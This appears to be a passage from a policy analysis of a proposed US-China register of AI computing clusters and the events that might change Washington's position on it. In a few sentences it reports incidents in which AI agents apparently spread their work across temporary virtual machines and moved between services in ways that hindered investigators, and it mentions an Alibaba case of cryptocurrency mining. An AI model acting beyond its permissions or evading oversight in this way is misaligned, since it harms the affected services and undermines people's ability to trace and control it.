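### If the next incident does real damage

Whether a worse accident would help depends largely on where it came from. The reactions below are inferences from how Washington responded in 2026.

| Source of the damage | Likely first demand | Effect on support for a register |
|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory's model, on a known cluster | Stricter rules for laboratories | Small |
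| A Chinese company's model | Sanctions and tighter chip controls | Probably negative |
| A large cluster that nobody can identify | A search for the chips | Positive |
| Machines rented from many cloud companies | Identity checks on cloud customers | Small |

An attack from an unidentified cluster would make the most direct case for declarations, because officials would want a list of clusters to search. The July incident was partly like this, since Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. But the agents had spread their work over many temporary virtual computers and kept moving between online services, so a list of large clusters would not have led investigators to them quickly.

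A destructive incident would probably sway moderates in both parties and Republicans such as John Kennedy, who already wants a kill switch for advanced models. It would also make Trump's talk of hoaxes much harder to defend.

The same incident could make the security agencies more secretive. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its public website offline to review what it had published about nuclear plants. If attackers had damaged a data center, officials might likewise resist a proposal to give China a list of the others. Public anger could also lead to demands to stop construction. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns that serious harm could lead to badly designed measures such as broad bans on new data centers. Politicians who had just won such a ban might see little need for a register.

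### An offer from Beijing

If China offered to hand over its own list of clusters first, including its smuggled chips, Trump's complaint about opening up would be much weaker, because the offer would be a concession. It might also sway security hawks such as Brian Mast.

American officials would have to check whether the terms cover chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP repeats a White House assertion that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, on Nvidia chips it accessed through cloud services in Thailand. A declaration that covered only clusters in Chinese territory would omit those chips. Washington could ask China to report them, but it would then have to report what American companies rent abroad.

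So far Beijing has given little sign of making such an offer. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) cites a warning from a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology. The Townhall columnist met similar suspicion in Beijing. When he mentioned American-Soviet nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

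Leicht and Singer (2026) are more hopeful in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview that the Carnegie Endowment published in September. Singer thinks China's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects current geopolitics rather than a permanent position. He says it may change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Alibaba incident is a small example of such evidence, although mining cryptocurrency is far from catastrophic.

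The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib would not wait for this. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they argue that China will not accept an agreement on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Hawks who would never support a concession to China might accept an agreement produced by American pressure.

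Goldstein and Salib's proposal for persuading Beijing suits limits on AI development better than it suits a register. A register would not keep China behind the United States in AI, so China has less reason to refuse one and Washington should need less pressure to get it. A trade threat would also risk economic harm to the United States. China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need, during the two countries' 2025 trade dispute, and it could do so again. Trump left the September summit promising that "our farmers are going to be happy" (Holland and Brunnstrom, 2026, *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*). He would have to risk those gains for an agreement that he doesn't want at present.

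Thorbecke takes the opposite view and wants AI safety talks kept apart from the economic contest. The events of November only partly support her. The administration tightened its chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent still reported an understanding on military AI afterwards. Some pressure evidently doesn't prevent talks, although a chip rule is much milder than throttled trade.

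An offer from China could easily backfire in Washington. Republicans who already see foreign influence behind data center protests would ask why Beijing wanted the exchange so much. If China requested advanced chips in return, the agreement would lose the support of many House Democrats too. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note from December 2, describes a choice in American policy between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of chip controls, with a middle path more likely than either. A register would fit most easily into a transactional approach, but Washington would also be most tempted under that approach to trade chips for the register.

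A surprise is possible because so much depends on Trump and Xi. Before the September summit, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose headline continues "Don't count them out either."

### A smaller American lead

Trump objects to opening up because the United States is ahead, so a smaller lead ought to weaken his objection. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched recent American ones at reasoning, Goldstein and Salib (2025) similarly argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that international collaboration was the rational American response.

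Washington responded differently. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and about six months later his AI Action Plan set out to achieve "unchallenged" dominance. This is only one case, and Goldstein and Salib were arguing about what the government should do, not predicting what it would do. But it suggests that Washington's first reaction to Chinese progress is to try to develop AI faster.

IFP would prefer a larger American lead over China in AI. It estimates the current lead at about eight months and says the United States has roughly ten times as much AI compute. It thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with action against companies that copy American models, could extend the lead to more than two years in the best case. American officials and companies could then justify spending more time on safety. Anthropic makes much the same argument.

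IFP estimates that by the end of 2026, Chinese organizations will be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos, whose hacking skills alarmed Washington in the spring. Whether they can by then will indicate how large the American lead is. If they can, Congress is more likely to respond with the AI OVERWATCH Act than with an exchange of lists.

Uncertainty about who is ahead might do more to change the American position than a small lead would. A government that doesn't know whether it is ahead has the most to learn from its rival's register, and a president who was unsure might concede something to see it. But in the late 1950s, when many American politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, satellite photographs rather than Soviet declarations persuaded them that the United States was well ahead. If intelligence agencies can likewise count Chinese chips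 well enough by themselves, the security hawks will have no reason to give anything in return for China's declarations.

### Better tools for checking

A working method of verifying declarations without exposing secrets would partly address the objections of other opponents, namely cloud companies, the Pentagon and senators who expect China to cheat.

The tools are not ready. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent", and by some optimistic measures barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side, according to IFP. It proposes a program to change this:

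1. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI industry would lead a consortium to fund and test verification technology.
2. The consortium would provide hardware for experiments, which might cost tens of millions of dollars for an ideal prototyping cluster, and would help build a pilot data center whose work outsiders could verify.
3. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would start their own programs.
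4. Intelligence agencies would get better at finding foreign compute without the other country's help.

The consortium would also run a contest. Each team would get a small cluster, perhaps under one megawatt, and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that a rival had broken one. The contest is a sensible way to find weaknesses before a real adversary does. But each team's cluster would be known from the start, so the contest as described would test claims about declared chips but not the search for hidden ones. It would be useful to add a round in which some teams hid a second cluster.

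IFP's model is Project Vela, a Pentagon research program on detecting nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, four years before there was a treaty to verify, and its first satellites reached orbit within days of the test ban taking effect. By analogy, a first compute declaration could cover only the very large sites, which each government can already check from outside, and leave the rest until the tools improve.

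Two of the other recommendations would help a register more directly. Under the first, the Commerce Department would track who buys American chips and maintain a registry of them, which would give officials a rough list of American clusters before they asked any owner. Under the second, American diplomats would use the new dialogue with China to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. Trump has already agreed to the dialogue, so the second recommendation involves little that he has refused.

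Better verification tools could still make some opponents more resistant. Companies that see a register as the first step toward limits on training would notice that IFP wants verification partly so that governments can enforce such limits. Nvidia might also object to new monitoring features in its chips. If the United States could find foreign compute without consent, that would strengthen the argument that it does not need to exchange lists of computing clusters.

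### January 2029

The Constitution bars Trump from a third elected term, so someone else should take office on January 20, 2029. This is the only one of the five triggers with a set date, and it would remove the one opponent who can block American participation by himself. A Republican successor such as JD Vance might keep Trump's policy. A Democrat would probably be more open to talks, but the last Democratic president only ordered owners to report their clusters to the federal government, and he is not known to have proposed sharing those reports with another government.

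A Democratic president could also lose Republican votes that Trump would have won, because many Republican senators who would support an agreement he made with Xi would feel free to attack the same text from a Democrat. If the new president then used an executive agreement, the register could become a partisan symbol, as the Paris climate agreement did, and the next Republican administration might stop filing declarations.

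Supporters who wait until 2029 will also face a harder technical problem, because better algorithms keep shrinking the cluster that a given job needs. The table starts with a job that needs 100,000 H100s in December 2026. It applies the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume and the tenfold gain that IFP thinks possible.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | H100s needed in January 2029 |
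|---|---|
| Threefold | About 10,000 |
| Tenfold | About 750 |

Outsiders can reliably find sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. A register negotiated today could cover the most important clusters and still be checked from outside. By 2029, on the faster estimate, a register with the same purpose would have to include sites that neither government could reliably find, so negotiators would need to ask for inspections from the start.
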